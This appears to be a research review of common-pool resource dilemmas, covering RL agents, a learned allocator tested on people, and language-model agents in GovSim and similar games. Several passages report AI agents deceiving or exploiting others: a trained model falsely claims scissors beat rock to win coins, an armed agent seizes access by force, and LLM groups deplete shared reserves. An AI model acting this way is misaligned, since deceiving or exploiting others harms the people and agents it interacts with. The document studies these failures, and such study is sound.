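Danassis and colleagues report that the signal raised the total catch by 258% on average and by up to 3,306%. The largest gain came with eight agents at M = 0.4, where the fish lasted only 11 steps without the signal, so it mostly reflects the fish surviving longer. With the signal, the fish also survived across a 46% wider range of scarcity on average. In the scarcest settings, they died out with or without the signal.

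The claim in the paper's abstract that the signal "consistently" improved welfare is too strong. Two agents at M = 0.5 caught 9% less with it, and sixteen agents showed no reliable difference at M = 0.6 or 0.7. Many groups that gained were still far below the best steady catch. Agents within a group had close to equal catches with and without the signal, so the gains didn't come from a few agents taking over, unlike the gains when apple pickers guarded territories.

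### Why a meaningless number can help

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing. A driver who goes while the other waits gains 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and both lose 10 if they go at the same time. Without a traffic light, one equilibrium is for the first driver always to go and the second always to wait, and another is the reverse. In a third, each driver goes at random with probability 1/11, and both average 0. A light that alternates gives each driver an average of 1/2. It needs no enforcement, because a driver who goes on red while the other goes on green loses 10 instead of getting 0.

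This is a correlated equilibrium. A signal suggests an action to each player, and no player gains by departing from its suggestion while the others follow theirs. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that every Nash equilibrium is a special case of this. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes it in machine learning terms as policies that share a source of randomness. The colours are arbitrary, so the crossing would work just as well if everyone swapped red and green.

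Learners don't find such equilibria automatically. Garrido-Merchán points out that no-regret learners reach only a weaker kind, called coarse correlated equilibria, though they are often said to reach the full kind. In a coarse equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before seeing its suggestion, but a player might gain by disobeying a particular suggestion after seeing it. To reach the full kind, learners must also check, for each action they have used, whether another would have done better on those occasions.

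The fishery agents learned to take turns. In a group of four at M = 0.5, two agents harvested when the signal was 1 or 3, and the other two when it was 2 or 4. Without the signal, all the agents in sustainable groups of four fished on every step at about 40% effort. Two agents with a three-step signal alternated on the first two steps and both rested on the third. The cycle length didn't have to match the number of agents. For 32 agents, signals of 16 to 48 steps all raised the catch, and the longest raised it most.

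In the group of four, each agent has a selfish reason to keep to the schedule, because fishing out of turn risks collapsing the stock. Two agents at full effort take 63% of the stock, the most it can survive. A third would bring that to 95%, and all four would empty the fishery in one step.

That reason disappears in a large group. With 64 agents at M = 1, one more agent at full effort takes only about 1% of the stock. The best steady effort is 68% each. If one agent goes to full effort while the others stay at 68%, it catches about 45% more, and the others lose less than 1%. The clock doesn't change this. The larger groups may have done well because they stopped learning before any agent discovered this advantage. Training could end early once results had been stable for 200 episodes, and the groups of 64 at M = 1 stopped after about 2,000 of a possible 5,000. An easy test would be to let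 one agent keep learning while the other 63 stay as they are.

A signal would be useless to the hundred people choosing whether to drive or walk, because driving is better by 8 whatever colour it shows. Public advice to drivers had the same limit.

Agents don't need to take turns to get the best catch in this fishery, because steady moderate effort by everyone works as well as any schedule. The signal seems to help by making a sustainable pattern easier to find. Agents that explore without a shared signal will sometimes all fish hard at once, and when fish are scarce, one such step can end the episode. The signal's benefit still depends on the update rule. When Danassis and colleagues used DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions, the agents found no sustainable pattern with or without the signal.

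### Scores for apple pickers

Working in a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski trained ten selfish agents in a copy of the 2017 apple game and gave them information about each other. They had considered using reputation to modify rewards, but judged that unrealistic for a real commons.

Each agent could see the reputation score of every other agent in view, and a fixed formula updated the scores at every step. Picking an apple lowered an agent's score, and passing one without picking it raised the score. Both changes were larger for isolated apples, which matter most for regrowth. Tagging another agent with the beam also lowered the score. The team hoped agents would learn to tag greedy agents and leave the others alone.

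They compared three conditions:

- no tagging and no scores
- tagging but no scores
- tagging and scores

With reputation scores, the agents tagged each other slightly less. The scores had a negligible effect on rewards, sustainability and equality, much smaller than the effect of removing the beam. The write-up mentions three trials, apparently one per condition, so even the small drop in tagging could be due to chance.

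The team offered several explanations. In their runs, tagging lowered sustainability but raised the total reward, so the formula gave bad scores for behaviour that helped the group collect apples. It also wasn't clear that greedy agents got tagged more often than careful ones, and the ten agents may have behaved too much alike for the scores to separate them. The team spent most of the programme building its own version of the game, which left little time to try another formula.

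A better formula might not have been enough. A fishery agent can learn to use the clock on its own, because it only has to learn how much to fish at each count, and its own catch is the feedback. But an agent has no reason to protect its score unless others treat low scorers differently. An agent that wants apples gains about as much from removing a careful rival as from removing a greedy one, since either is gone for 25 steps. Ignoring the scores is therefore also a stable pattern, and learners start out in it.

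### How many agents have to take the score seriously

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a simpler game. Ten Q-learners met in random pairs, and each could give up 1 unit of reward to give its partner 5. After every encounter, a central rule labelled each agent good or bad. An agent became good by helping a good partner or refusing to help a bad one. In theory, this rule can sustain cooperation. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful neighbours, predict about 70% cooperation for a group of this size.

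The Q-learners ignored the labels and defected. They did no better than under a rule that labelled everyone bad. Even when help gave the recipient ten times what the helper gave up, the learners reached only about 40% of the possible gain.

The researchers then replaced some learners with fixed agents that helped only good partners. When these agents made up 20% of the group, cooperation jumped and the remaining learners copied their strategy. The jump came at about the same percentage in groups of other sizes.

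Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. An agent's label lasts only until its next encounter, so helping a good partner gives it a good label for one round. That label is worth 5 if the next partner is a fixed agent and nothing if the partner is a learner that always defects. If a share k of partners are fixed agents, the label is worth 5k on average. When k is above one fifth, this is more than the 1 that the agent gives up by helping. For one fixed agent among ten to be enough, help would have to be worth more than nine times what the helper gives up, and for one among a hundred, more than 99 times.

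The experiment also assumed that everyone accepted the central rule. When the learners had to label each other as well, the rest reached only 30% cooperation even with half the group fixed. Anastassacos and colleagues did better by adding a second reward for strategies that would do well against a copy of themselves. With that reward and the central rule, 5% fixed agents were enough for 90% cooperation, but adding the reward changes the agents' reward functions.

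Labels also work when agents are rewarded immediately for acting on them. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that pick berries, one kind of which is poisonous after a delay. When an agent ate a forbidden berry, the others saw it change colour. An agent gained a net reward of 15 for hitting a marked agent with a beam and lost 20 for hitting an unmarked one. The agents first learned to punish marked agents and then to avoid the forbidden berries. Without the rule, they never learned to avoid the poison.

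Forbidding a second, harmless berry gave the agents more practice at punishing and raised the group's reward in the middle of training. But the researchers had built a reward for punishing into the game. The apple pickers had no such reward, which may be why they never learned to read the scores.

### Newer work on reputation and norms

Some recent designs use reputation to change how agents learn. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), Q-learners with low reputations explore more and those with high reputations explore less. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents with high reputations give more weight to what they learn from their neighbours. Both papers report more cooperation without adding rewards for cooperating. Ren (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lets agents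 assign reputations themselves, then uses the reputations to alter rewards.

Other studies test whether agents can infer a group's rules from what it punishes. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes a sanction as both evidence that a rule exists and a motive to obey it. Its experiments cover only the evidence, partly because designers can often build the motive to comply into machines. In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer joins six to ten agents and has to work out a hidden rule. A red cross appears for one step on any agent that has been sanctioned. The other agents follow scripts, so the experiment tests whether the newcomer can interpret existing sanctions but doesn't show how selfish learners would come to impose them.

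### Could one agent be the clock?

A signal doesn't have to mean anything, so a clever agent could supply one by keeping a visible schedule, such as fishing on odd days and staying in port on even days. It would lose little by doing this, since it could fish harder on the days it went out. No experiment seems to have tested this.

The agents in Danassis and colleagues' study couldn't have used one boat's schedule as a signal, because they saw no boats but their own. They would have had to detect the schedule from their catches, which one agent among 64 changes by about 1%. Agents that could see the boat would still need to learn while it was following the schedule. If they could already see a calendar, they wouldn't need the boat as a clock.

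An agent that can measure the fish stock could give the others a more useful signal than a calendar. If it fished only when fish were plentiful, the others could learn from its boat's movements what they couldn't observe themselves. They would have a reason to watch the boat, at least while the group was small enough for each of them to gain from letting the stock recover. But once they stopped fishing whenever the boat was in port, a selfish agent could leave it there and secretly fish with another.

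## A learned allocator for groups of people

An agent that decides how much each user receives has much more influence over users than a clock or a reputation score, which leaves them free to take as much as before. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained such an allocator and tested it on groups of four people.

### The rules of the game

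The common pool starts with 200 units. In each round, the allocator offers each player part of it, or nothing. Players keep as much of their offer as they like and return the rest. The units they keep are their earnings. Each returned unit adds 1.4 units to the pool, which never holds more than 200. If the pool reaches zero, it stays there.

The main games lasted 40 rounds. The players didn't know this, and a random draw decided how many rounds counted towards their bonus, so they had little reason to wait until the end to take more for themselves.

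If the allocator divides a full pool equally, each player gets 50 units. The pool refills exactly if the players return 71% of what they receive. The group can then keep 57 units a round, or more than 2,200 over the game. If everyone keeps everything in the first round, the group gets 200 units and the game ends.

Whether a selfish player gains by returning units depends on how the allocator divides the pool afterwards. Koster and colleagues compared their allocator with simple rules that hand out the whole pool R in every round. Player i is offered

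$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Here cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round. With w = 1 everyone gets an equal offer, and with w = 0 offers are proportional to returns. A mixed rule uses w = 0.5.

Under the equal rule, a returned unit grows to 1.4 and is split among the four players, so the player who returned it gets back only 0.35 in the next round. Under the proportional rule, that player gets the whole 1.4, as long as the pool is below its limit. This in effect gives each player a private account that grows by 40% a round. For any w, if all four players return the same amount, a player who returns one extra unit gets back 1.4(1 − 0.75w) for it in the next round.

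Under the proportional rule, however, a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and are out for good. This works like a grim trigger, except that it punishes only the player who returned nothing.

### From recorded games to an allocator

A neural network learning by trial and error would ruin many real games before it learned to allocate well, so the researchers began by recording people playing. They collected 303 games under random allocation and simple rules, trained a pilot allocator, and collected another 234 games with it.

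The researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network received the current offers, the last round's returns and the size of the pool, retained information from earlier rounds, and predicted what share of an offer a person would return. They kept four versions that earned a lot under the simple rules and little under random allocation. This selection could have made the networks more cooperative than people, but their games later closely matched those of new players.

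The allocator then trained in games with the imitations. Its inputs were the pool and each player's last offer and return, and it had a memory of the game so far. Its reward was the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds. It could leave units in the pool but couldn't keep any itself. Like the shapers, it learned in simulation, so emptying the pool by mistake harmed nobody.

Finally, the researchers tested the allocator on 640 new people in 160 groups, using it in 40 groups and each simple rule in 40 others. The second column below comes from the formula above, and the other columns give the results.

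| Rule | What an extra returned unit brings its owner next round | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players still in | Inequality of earnings (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.35 | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 0.88 | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 1.40 | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned allocator | Varies | 65% | probably 55% | just over 0.2 |

The 55% figure probably refers to all 40 games, although the paper describes it as a share of the games that lasted. Of the 40 games, 26 (65%) lasted, and 55% of 26 isn't a whole number, while 55% of 40 is exactly 22.

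Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules mostly because all the players earned little. Players under the learned allocator earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The pool survived about as often under both, so much of the gain must have come from higher earnings in the games where it survived. The proportional rule often left a single player in control of the pool, which ended the tragedy of the commons because the pool was no longer shared.

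### What the allocator had learned

The allocator divided the pool more equally when it was full and was stricter when it was low. In simulated games, its offers changed in the same way when the researchers gave it false information about the pool's size. It also shut out players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back in.

A player who plans ahead can exploit short exclusions. Keeping a full offer of 50 earns as much as a restrained player earns in three and a half rounds. If the allocator excludes the player for only two rounds and then makes another full offer, keeping everything each time earns more than restraint. Exclusions of at least three rounds remove this advantage.

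From this behaviour, Koster and colleagues drew a simpler rule. It uses the same formula as before, but w now depends on the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The exponent of 22 gave the highest total earnings with the imitated players. It makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

| Pool in the next round | Weight on equal division, w | What an extra returned unit brings its owner | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
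|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.002 | 1.40 | 0.07 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.37 | 1.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 15 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.35 at most | 50 |

The third column again assumes that all four players return the same amount. Its values stay above 1 until the pool reaches about 191. Four selfish players who looked only one round ahead, and valued that round as much as the present one, would therefore have a reason to hold the pool near that level. Together they could then keep 55 units a round, close to the maximum of 57.

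Suppose the pool is full and one player keeps all 50 units while the others each return 71%. The pool falls to 150. Under the rule, the greedy player then gets 0.07 units and can't return any of it, because players can return only whole units. The other three still get about 50 each. The greedy player can take part again once the others have rebuilt the pool to about 169, which requires each of them to return a little over 40 of their 50 units. A learner that sometimes explores by returning nothing would get another chance under this rule, but not under the proportional one.

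### More experienced players

In a second experiment, again with 40 groups per rule, players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the learned allocator, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then retrained the allocator on 990 recorded games and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Players earned more in total under the retrained allocator, but their earnings were again less equal.

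Players clearly preferred the simple rule to the learned allocator. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and more of them wanted to play with it again. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but described only the learned allocator's goal.

In the last experiment, eighty groups played three games in a row, which gave players time to learn. Half the groups had the new allocator and half had the proportional rule. The instructions for the proportional-rule groups explained that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third with the allocator and fell with the proportional rule. So there was no sign that people were learning to exploit the allocator's forgiveness, and telling the proportional-rule groups how to sustain the pool wasn't enough to make them do it.

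The players were all people from the UK and the USA, not independent learning algorithms. An algorithm that weighted the next round at less than 71% of the present one would keep everything, even under the proportional rule.

### Fifty overlapping pools

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) gave a learned planner many small pools to divide. Each of the 50 simulated agents has a pool that it shares with its neighbours in a network, and agents have four neighbours on average. Cooperators contribute to every pool they belong to, and defectors contribute nothing. Each pool grows by half, up to a limit, and the planner divides it among its members. Agents tend to copy neighbours who earn more, and an agent that becomes too poor can't cooperate.

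Cooperation fell almost to zero under equal division. Proportional division kept it at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the learned planner brought cooperation close to 100% within 200 steps, with a Gini of about 0.3. Most of that inequality came from the network, because hubs belong to more pools. Even full cooperation and equal division would give a Gini of 0.28.

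The planner needed a lot of help to learn this. A training run counted as a success if cooperation rose above 90%. All eight runs without guidance failed, and so did all eight in which the planner could imitate only the equal and proportional rules. When it could also imitate a version of the simple rule from the 2025 study, seven of eight runs succeeded. The guidance ended halfway through training, so the planner could depart from it later.

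On new networks and over 20,000 steps, the planner's results worsened on two of the four network types. A simpler rule the researchers distilled from it maintained its performance on all four. It is mostly proportional, but it divides some of the hubs' pools more equally and lets agents with few neighbours keep more of their own pools.

The two studies differ on how to divide resources when they are scarce. In the 2025 study, when the pool is low, the simple rule gives almost nothing to players who returned nothing. On networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, Oin and colleagues' planner came closest to equal division in the poorest neighbourhoods, where it gave the equal rule a weight of about 40%. This could make sense because an agent that falls below the minimum can't contribute. But the 40% figure is uncertain because the distilled version matched the planner least well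 in those neighbourhoods.

The study shows that allocation can work with many more than four users, at least when a planner sees the whole network. Its agents copy their neighbours, so it is weaker evidence about independent learners.

### Control over access

The allocator changes what players can earn by returning units, but not what they value. Under every rule, they earn one point for each unit they keep. *The AI Economist*, a study of learned tax policies, describes agents' "effective reward functions" as depending on the planner's policy. The allocator changes players' reward functions in that loose sense, but so does any fisher whose catch leaves less for others. Everything the allocator offers comes from the pool, whereas the mediator who steered learners with payments needed money of its own.

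One clever agent can therefore prevent the tragedy without altering anyone's utility function, if it controls access. Suppose instead that it lacks this control and is one of the four players under the equal rule, returning all 50 of its units every round and earning nothing. The pool then survives as long as the other three return 62% of their offers instead of 71%, but they still get back only 0.35 units in the next round for each unit they return.

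If the clever player returns less whenever the others do, the smaller pool hurts everyone, including those who returned plenty. An allocator can cut off one player and leave the others' offers unchanged. This also removes the limit that group size put on reciprocity, because with N players a returned unit brings its owner 1.4/N under the equal rule but 1.4 under the proportional rule, however large N is. The allocator must know what each player returned, though, which gets harder in a large group.

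Interventions that don't control access to the resource tend to have weaker effects. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people sharing a resource a default amount to extract. A low default reduced extraction only for a while. The review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes more encouraging experiments on networks. In one, a simple AI system placed among people who were choosing whether to cooperate with their neighbours increased cooperation. In another, a system increased cooperation by advising people to drop uncooperative partners, which is harder for users of a common pool to do.

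### Who grants the power, and for what purpose

In the 2025 study, the experimenters gave the allocator its power. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their game differs from the usual commons, where users help themselves, and that their designer "can set quotas on extraction". In a real fishery, somebody would also have to stop boats that ignored their quota. The armed agent in the apple game, by contrast, took control of access by force and used it to feed itself.

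Users might agree to hand over this power. In earlier experiments cited by Koster and colleagues, people often chose to join games in which they could punish or expel free riders. Hardin recommended this kind of coercion by agreement. The owners of software agents would have to agree to it, and they would need a way to exclude the agent of any owner who refused.

They would also have to agree on what the allocator should maximise. An allocator rewarded for total earnings gets the same reward however those earnings are divided, and players preferred the simple rule even though the retrained allocator earned them more. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had instead trained an allocator to win votes. Their groups of four shared the proceeds of a joint investment, and in most groups one player started each round with more coins than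 the others. The allocator won 66% of the votes against equal division and 61% against paying players in proportion to their contributions.

Voting could have encouraged the allocator to favour the three poorer players at the expense of the richer one. A version trained on simulated rational players did this. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less. Of the people who tried both versions, 57% preferred the one trained on imitations of real players.

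An owner could use the same training method to make an allocator that maximised the owner's income. The players' main defence would be to stop contributing, as the richer player did, but in a commons that can collapse for good, this would hurt them as much as the owner.

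## Language-model agents sharing a resource

Agents built on large language models can discuss a commons with each other, which none of the learning agents described so far could do. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. An agent built on one receives a written description of its situation and writes its next action.

A language-model agent can adapt in two ways. Within a conversation, its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) stay fixed, and its behaviour changes only because its input includes a record of earlier rounds. Alternatively, its developer can keep training it, using an update rule that adjusts its weights based on the rewards it receives as it plays. Only a model whose weights change in response to its own rewards is an independent learner in the strict sense.

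A model in training has a reward function that other agents' messages cannot alter. A model with fixed weights has only an instruction, such as to maximise its catch, and the tendencies left by earlier training. Other agents' messages enter the same input as that instruction, so if a persuasive message leads the model to catch fewer fish, it is hard to say whether its utility function has changed.

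### Five models around a lake

The best-known test of language models in a commons is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its three scenarios, agents catch fish from a lake, graze sheep on a shared pasture, or run factories that pollute a river. The mathematics is the same in all three. Each group consists of five copies of one model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025).

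The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then learn what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake is dead. Five agents can therefore take 10 tons each per month, or 120 tons each over the twelve months of a run, but only 20 tons each if they empty the lake at once.

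When the lake is below its limit, a ton left in the water becomes two tons, or 0.4 tons for each of the five agents if they share it equally. An agent therefore gets back less than half of what it leaves, unless its restraint affects what the others do.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model fifteen times, five times per scenario:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent |
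|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | None | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

Most of the models used up the resource in the first month or two. They did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, perhaps because the fishing scenario has only one quantity to track.

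When the researchers removed the discussions between agents, the four models with the best survival rates overused the resource by 22% more. In their discussions, the agents mostly agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. Only about 1% of their remarks fell into the category that included punishing others or excusing oneself, so their cooperation seems to have rested more on agreement than on threats.

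The researchers also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups then survived four months longer, and each agent caught 29 more units. But the sentence included the sustainable limit, which many models were bad at calculating. Having that number may therefore have helped the agents as much as the moral reasoning did. A version that asked the question without giving the number would help to separate the two effects.

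In another test, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle into sustainable fishing before a fifth joined them. The newcomer's prompt told it to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. The share of runs that lasted twelve months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others had talked to it.

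This test reverses the clever agent's problem, because the group is already restrained and the newcomer is greedy. It shows that words can sometimes change a greedy agent's behaviour within a conversation. But the newcomer's weights never changed, so the test can't show whether it would still have cut back after training on its own catch.

### One leader among eight or twenty

Researchers still use GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-governance in a GovSim commons. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues extended GovSim to larger groups and gave some of the groups leaders.

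Each group has eight agents, or twenty in one set of runs, and a run lasts up to six cycles. The remaining stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, which makes the sustainable catch harder to judge. A leader writes a policy before each harvest but can't force anyone to obey it. After the harvest, only the leader sees how much each agent actually took, and it writes a report that opens the discussion.

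In the fixed-leader runs, one agent leads throughout. Its prompt gives it one of four attitudes, and the other agents' prompts are neutral. The table shows runs in which the prompts also included an instruction to be honest. Each setting had ten runs, and the total catch is for the whole group.

| Leader | 8 copies of GPT-4o: runs that lasted | Total catch | 20 copies of GPT-4.1: runs that lasted | Total catch |
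|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 118 | 0% | 100 |
| Competitive | 0% | 101 | 10% | 105 |
| Looks after itself | 40% | 165 | 10% | 111 |
| Altruistic | 80% | 182 | 70% | 137 |
| Looks after the group | 90% | 221 | 100% | 173 |

Without a leader, all ten groups of agents running the newer GPT-4.1 took the entire stock in the first cycle, doing no better than the weakest models in the original GovSim. With one leader who looked after the group, all ten lasted to the end.

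One agent among twenty changed the outcome, and its influence must have come mostly from what it wrote rather than from its own restraint. A leader who looked after the group took about 1.5 units per cycle, when an equal share of a full stock was 5. Altruistic leaders took even less, but their groups did somewhat worse.

Part of that influence may come from timing. A leader's policy reaches the agents before they harvest, while a group without a leader has no discussion until after the first harvest. By then, the groups of twenty had already used up the resource. None of the settings gave leaderless agents the same advice in a neutral announcement, so we can't tell how much the leader added beyond an early warning.

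Faulkner and colleagues emphasise elections. Across all their models and settings, groups that elected a leader each cycle survived 129% longer than leaderless groups and caught 55% more. They also did better than the average group with a fixed leader, but that average includes the competitive leaders. In both columns above, a fixed leader who looked after the group outperformed the average elected one, so elections seem useful mainly as protection against a bad leader.

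The other agents in these runs had no reward signal from which to learn that ignoring the policy benefited them, so their obedience is weak evidence about how independent learners would respond to a leader.

### A shared energy reserve

Newer models still exhaust a shared resource when they can't talk. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 by putting four copies of each model in charge of four households that share an energy reserve.

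Each household has 7.25 kWh of surplus electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if every household stores its whole surplus, each is 2.75 kWh short, and the group is 11 kWh short. A household can draw on the reserve, switch off some appliances, or buy from the grid. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full, and refills fastest at that level, like a fish stock.

Each agent was prompted to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The prompt also included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no instruction to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents saw the state of the reserve but not each other's choices. Each run lasted 24 rounds, though the agents didn't know this.

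The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled. The table gives the reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it refills fastest, as a fraction of that level. Each figure is averaged over ten runs.

| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
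| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 9.17 kWh, more reasoning | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could meet their needs and ran it down when it couldn't. At the slowest refill rate, 29 of the 30 runs without extra reasoning ended with a nearly empty reserve. The households had to buy electricity from the grid, more than 90% of it in the second half of the run. Letting the models reason for longer helped Gemini a great deal but had no clear effect on the other two.

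The agents could have avoided this at little cost. At the slowest rate, the group needed 1.83 kWh more per night than the reserve could replace, or less than half a kWh per household. If we ignore wear on the battery, one household could have closed the gap alone by drawing 0.92 kWh from the reserve and buying 1.83 kWh from the grid, which is less than the 2.75 kWh it has to buy every night once the reserve is empty.

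One patient, selfish agent might therefore have saved this commons, and benefited itself, by taking little whatever the others did. This would work only if the other three didn't draw more when the reserve was fuller. One agent's restraint may not have been enough for the Gemini groups, which requested about 13.6 kWh a night in the first half of the run. Nobody has tested this strategy, although a test would only require replacing one of the four agents with a fixed rule.

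Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion a coordination failure. They base this on two calculations, one in which a planner picks a single policy for all four households to maximise the group's benefit, and one in which each household maximises its own. If each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, the reserve survives in both. If the weight is 0.90, selfish households deplete it about as badly as the language models did.

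Patient selfish agents would have kept the reserve going, so this isn't quite Hardin's tragedy, in which sensible self-interest leads to ruin. But the results don't establish that a lack of coordination was the cause. The researchers acknowledge that poor planning or a poor understanding of how the reserve refills could have produced the same pattern. Putting one copy of the model in charge of all four households would help to settle this. If it emptied the reserve too, coordination couldn't be the main problem.

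### Seven agents and too few places

Some shared resources, such as charging stations for electric cars, refill immediately but can serve only a few users at once. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents competing for between one and six places. In each round, an agent either tries to get a place or stays away. The system is overloaded if more agents try than there are places.

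An agent wins a round if it tries to use the resource and there is room, or if it stays away and there is an overload. Each agent uses a very small language model to predict demand from the numbers in recent rounds. Some agents tend to try when the prediction suggests there will be room, and others tend to do the opposite. Johnson made the populations more sophisticated in stages, by mixing different models, letting each agent's tendency adapt, and letting agents form groups with others of similar tendencies.

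In the simplest comparison group, each agent flips a biased coin and tries for a place with probability C/N, where C is the number of places and N is the number of agents. This group caused the fewest overloads when there were places for less than about half the agents. When there were places for more than about 60%, the most sophisticated groups did best and almost never overloaded the system.

The gap was largest when the resource had room for only one agent. The most sophisticated agents then overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, whereas seven agents choosing at random, each with a 1/7 chance of using it, would overload it in 26%.

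Self-interest explains only a small part of this gap, and the rest comes from agents making the same choice at the same time. If the other six flip such coins, an agent wins 40% of rounds by trying and 21% by staying away, so a selfish agent would try more often. But if all seven used the same probability and none could gain by changing it, each would try about 18% of the time and the system would be overloaded in 37% of rounds.

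The comparison also favours the coins, because Johnson set their probability using the number of places and agents, which the language-model agents did not know. The title overstates what the experiment shows, because the models themselves did not become more intelligent. Their weights stayed fixed, and the adaptation and grouping came from code added around them.

Johnson reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had one place, agents that followed their predictions won 84% of rounds in the most sophisticated groups. There was room in only 8.5% of rounds, so about nine in ten of those wins must have come from staying away, and the agents rarely got to use the resource.

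Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tried a similar game with commercial models and told them how many agents and places there were. With four agents and two places, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8%. Agents that decided by flipping a coin would overload it in 31%.

Mori and Johnson warn that these runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. In groups of three larger models with one place, personality alone changed the share of overloaded rounds from 25% with cautious agents to 89% with optimistic ones. I would therefore not conclude from these runs that larger models are worse at sharing.

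### Models trained by playing

Language models that initially cooperate in such games tend to stop when each is trained only on its own reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families this way in three two-player games, and all of them ended up playing greedily. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they began with higher payoffs than mutual defection gives but lost this advantage during training.

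One of the games, Trust-and-Split, lets two players exchange messages before they divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. These roles vary from round to round. To divide the coins, each player proposes how many to take. If both ask for all ten, they get five each.

If the player who values the coins more always gets all ten, both players average 50 per round. If both always demand everything, they average 27.5. After ordinary training, the models truthfully told each other their hands, then demanded all the coins.

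Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent favour or punish its partner depending on how the interaction has gone, changed this:

| Players in Trust-and-Split | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy models | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two models trained on summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards against greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 41.6 | 41.6 |
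| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment models cooperated fairly well with each other and lost little to a greedy partner. The models trained on summed rewards cooperated better with each other but were easy to exploit.

The researchers then kept one player's weights fixed and trained a new model against it, using only the new model's own payoff. When the fixed player was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model not trained for this game, the learner learned to exploit it. Sometimes the learner falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model, set to use little reasoning, accepted this. When the fixed player was an Advantage Alignment model, the learner found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

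In that last test, a single agent steered an independent learner towards cooperation by reciprocating, without changing the learner's reward function or update rule. A single fair player can do the same in a two-player public goods game. The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended with greedy agents, and all three attempts to train a model from another family, Olmo, failed.

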